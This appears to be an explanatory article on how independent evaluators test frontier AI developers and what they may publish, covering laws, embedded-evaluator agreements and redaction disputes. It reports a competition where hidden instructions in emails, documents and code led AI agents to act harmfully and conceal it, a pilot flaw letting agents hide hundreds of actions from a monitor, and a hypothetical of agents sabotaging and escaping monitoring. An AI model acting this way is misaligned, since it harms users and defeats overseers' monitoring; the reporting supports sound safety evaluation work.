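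Contestants hid instructions in material, such as emails, documents or code, that an AI agent would read while working for a user. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer to the user. The competition covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer.

The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of them succeeded, or about 3.2%. Every model sometimes failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable and Claude Opus 4.5 the least. The researchers named the models, which let customers compare them. METR had avoided inviting such comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report.

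The organisers gave the two government bodies the full set of attacks and each participating developer only the attacks on its own models. Everyone else had only the paper, the testing software and the small published sample.

The arrangement lets each developer repair its own models without seeing a list of its competitors' weaknesses, but a developer can miss relevant attacks. If an attack works on models from two companies and no contestant tries it on a third company's model, the third company won't find the attack in its own data, even if its model has the same weakness. This could easily happen, because Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

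The two government bodies are best placed to notice such gaps because they can compare attacks across all the models. They could try the attack on the third company's model or warn the company in general terms. Irregular could have made a similar comparison across its clients, but as their supplier it had a business interest in keeping each of them happy. The government bodies don't need the developers' fees, though they depend on developers' cooperation to test models before release.

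## Laws and standards on what evaluators must disclose

Gray Swan and its government partners decided who would receive each finding before they published their competition results. Few laws specify who receives the findings of ordinary evaluations. Most existing rules cover what developers publish about their own testing, and leave the evaluator's contract to determine what the evaluator may publish. It is useful to compare the rules by who sees the evaluator's full report, what the public must receive, what the developer may redact, and whether the evaluator's methods are protected.

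### Legal duties in Europe and America

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. For the riskiest models, the code requires tests by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" (quoted in Charnock et al.). It allows exceptions, for instance if a developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

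Each signatory sends the European AI Office a report on its model's risks. The signatory includes any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements permit, and must let the evaluators control the publication of their findings. The public receives at most a summary of the signatory's report. The signatory may remove commercially sensitive information from the summary, and anything whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards.

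The code gives more protection to evaluators who test a model after its release. A signatory may not train on their prompts or the model's answers without permission, which protects their methods from contamination. The signatory's procedure for disclosing flaws may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The supplier terms that OpenAI published in 2025 set no deadline.

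California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to publish the evaluators' reports. It may redact text to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months.

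| Rule | Status in November 2026 | Whom it binds | Effect on outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In operation | Developers that signed it | Requires outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers | Requires disclosure of evaluators' involvement |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Developers | Largely follows SB 53 |
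| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | Large developers | Requires a yearly audit |
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Organisations that want a state designation | Sets conditions for the designation; no developer has to hire them |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration by 2029 | AI auditors | Requires auditors to register |

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the American laws in the table from Illinois downwards. An independent verification organisation is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Under SB 813, a California agency will designate organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. An evaluator may have to explain its methods to the agency to be designated, which is different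 from publishing its attacks or test questions.

Illinois is the only one of these states that will require developers to undergo an outside audit. Kalkar and colleagues describe the audits as covering catastrophic risk, but the clause that Charnock and colleagues quote covers only compliance with the law's own requirements. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had followed its published safety framework even if the framework was weak. The auditor must be competent and financially independent of the developer. Requiring an audit does not by itself require anyone to publish the auditor's evidence.

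Under two federal proposals, licensed organisations would assess the largest developers twice a year. One of the proposals, a discussion draft from June 2026, would also protect those organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection could make evaluators less afraid to report bad news. But if the law let developers choose their evaluators, a developer could still punish an evaluator by ending its access.

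### The embedded evaluators pledged in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Amodei wanted the evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

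Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that the sources' description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI denied that it wanted approval over the full text of reports, and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

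Anthropic announced more definite terms on 15 October, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* summarises. It is creating three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio began here, with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
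- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, and they may challenge the redactions in public.
- METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights. Six of its employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

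Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and may require only narrowly defined redactions, so how much METR can publish depends heavily on that definition. METR's November assessment was heavily redacted, but those redactions may have followed older terms because METR had begun the work in August. Its next report should be a better test of the new terms.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, a commercial firm owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the companies they assess. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it could also have a right to approve Faculty's reports. Faculty,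 the evaluator with the closest commercial ties, would then have less freedom to publish than METR, which takes no money from developers.

### What OpenAI's evaluators may publish

Before making its pledge, OpenAI had tried an embedded assessment over the summer, in which the two researchers from METR and Redwood Research attacked its internal monitoring system. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. One flaw they found would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected safeguards in use, but they hadn't verified this.

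On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that develops tools for studying AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that examines models' internal workings). Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of its terms, which are the most detailed. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

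Apollo also can't publish a claim on an employee's word alone. If a researcher at OpenAI tells Apollo that a safeguard often fails, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This requirement is sensible when an employee may be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI influence over facts that only its staff know. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may reveal the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

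Under its agreement, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. METR's first project covers misaligned behaviour in one large training run, which is narrower than what METR had proposed.

Zvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also thought the company had retreated from the pledge. The criticism of the access seems right, since a limited choice of documents and interviewees is less access than most employees have. Apollo's publication terms are still better than the summer pilot's, because Apollo can at least tell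 readers when a redaction matters.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presented the four agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page accord on 29 September. It commits the companies to using outside auditors but doesn't specify how the auditors should conduct reviews, according to Reuters. It therefore has no known provision that lets auditors publish their findings or entitles readers to a report. The accord is voluntary, so a developer could apparently comply with it by sharing an audit only with its own directors.

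### Assurance levels and reporting rules

Evaluators have proposed stronger conditions, which developers don't have to accept. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, issued AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions for independent testing. Charnock and colleagues draw on conditions the Forum set out for embedded work in 2026. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developer, and never accept payment that depends on the result.

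A reader also needs to know how far an evaluator could independently check the developer's claims. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. Level one is the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level two, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. The paper recommends level one for frontier AI in general and level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels three and four, which are not yet feasible, would require progressively less trust in the company, and an auditor at level four could rule out any deception serious enough to affect its conclusions.

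Readers can use a level to judge how much confidence an audit deserves without seeing the confidential material behind it. But a high level doesn't guarantee an informative public report. Under the same proposal, boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, while everyone else might get a summary or redacted version. The proposal would also protect audit criteria against gaming, which may require keeping some of the auditor's methods secret from the developer.

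Charnock and colleagues favor more public disclosure. They compare four levels for embedded assessments: nothing, a statement that the assessment happened, a summary of the findings, and a detailed report with the evidence. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter, covering methods, findings, limitations and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet carried out. The developer would publish a response with a timetable and its reasons for rejecting any recommendations.

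Their limits on redaction resemble Amodei's. A developer could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or owned by someone else, but could not remove a finding just because it looks bad. The commercial category could still cover much of the important information. For example, how fast a company's research is improving is both a trade secret and a measure of risk.

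The plan from Kalkar and colleagues would give the authorities more information and the public less. The company and a new oversight body would receive the full report. A regulator or court would also receive it if the company needed to correct something. A business that uses another company's model would learn how the model performs in its own product, but not the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies would get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations.

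Both papers discuss the developer's secrets more than the evaluator's. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record their planned methods before testing so that the oversight body can check them. That should discourage evaluators from changing a test to get the result they want, but a commercial evaluator would want to know who else could read the plan. Embedded evaluators who work on the developer's computers would find it even harder to hide their attack methods from the developer.

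### A bad result that depends on secret evidence

Suppose an embedded evaluator stages 40 acts of sabotage by AI agents, and the developer's monitoring system misses 12 (these numbers are invented). The evaluator can explain the failure only by describing confidential code and quoting internal logs.

Under the terms Charnock and colleagues recommend, the evaluator first reports the failure to a senior employee responsible for safety at the developer. It then sends the developer a draft of the public report. The developer has limited time to correct factual errors and to redact the code, the logs and, presumably until it has fixed the system, the details of how the agents escaped notice. The developer can't remove the figure of 12 out of 40 just because the figure is embarrassing. The evaluator publishes the figure and tells readers that important evidence is missing.

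The developer might reply that the figure itself is dangerous, because attackers could learn from it that the monitor is weak. The evaluator has editorial control, but the proposal doesn't name an outside judge of whether the redaction is legitimate. If the developer won the argument, the evaluator could still report that a redaction was material. Readers would then know that something important was missing, but not that the monitor had failed 30% of the time.

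If the developer didn't fix the monitor, the evaluator could take the matter to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues would like evaluators to be able to send a largely unredacted report to a government body in the most serious cases, but only as a later step, because developers may not agree to it while the assessments are voluntary. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, in which case the public would learn only the purpose and dates of the assessment.

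| Terms | Could the developer block the figure? | What could it redact? | Who else could see the full finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | No, unless it counts as sensitive | Sensitive information | The board, and perhaps later a government body |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | No | Confidential evidence stays out of the public statement | The oversight body, and a regulator or court if the fault needs correcting |
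| Anthropic's lowest tier | Yes, by refusing approval | Anything, in effect | Not announced |
| Anthropic's terms with METR | No | Narrowly defined categories | Not announced |
| OpenAI's terms with Apollo | Not for being unfavourable | Confidential information, including evidence | Not announced |

Kalkar and colleagues propose a better way to handle disputes. If the developer refused to hand over the logs, an arbitration authority could make a binding decision. If the evaluator still couldn't get them, it could report that it had insufficient evidence, so the developer wouldn't pass by withholding information. A panel of other evaluators would examine any dispute about the finding itself, and an unresolved dispute would stay visible in the record. The weakness is that most of these bodies don't exist yet. The public statement might also give only an overall result, in which case the authorities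 would know about the 12 failures but customers wouldn't.

### Security, trade secrets and reluctant developers

Developers reasonably object to embedded evaluators on security grounds, because evaluators may see sensitive material by accident as well as by request. Charnock and colleagues suggest background checks, supervision, activity logs and a ban on taking copies away. OpenAI used some of these precautions in its summer pilot, when the two researchers had escorts and used computers that never left the building. But a developer that controls an evaluator's notes and movements can also steer the investigation. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the oversight body check each evaluator's security and withdraw its designation after a serious lapse, so that the developer isn't the only judge of whom to trust.

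The companies also fear that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban might be tolerable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR couldn't work at both Anthropic and OpenAI at once, and nobody would be well placed to notice a weakness they shared. Observers could also discourage employees from speaking frankly, and METR has asked for private interviews with staff.

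Charnock and colleagues propose a waiting period before evaluators can join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors. This addresses the risk more directly but would make recruitment harder in a field with few qualified people. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody has established how much protection trade secrets need during an evaluation. Developers would be less willing to grant access if the protection were too weak, and could suppress findings if it were too strong.

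The hardest objection to answer is that strict disclosure rules may cause developers to avoid damaging tests. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators can wait until it expects a good result. It may also worry that a court will order the release of whatever it shares. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators agree in advance how to respond to such orders, and that developers promise not to sue evaluators who stay within the agreed scope. Connecticut's pilot scheme instead offers an incentive by letting a company that passes an independent verification use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit.

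The fear of losing developers' cooperation already affects what evaluators write. METR and Redwood told readers that they had changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

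Making evaluation compulsory would reduce that pressure. Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay into a common fund, and the fund's administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. Developers could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but they couldn't pick the one most likely to approve of them. Illinois has adopted only part of this idea. From 2028 it will require large developers to be audited, but each developer will still hire its own auditor.
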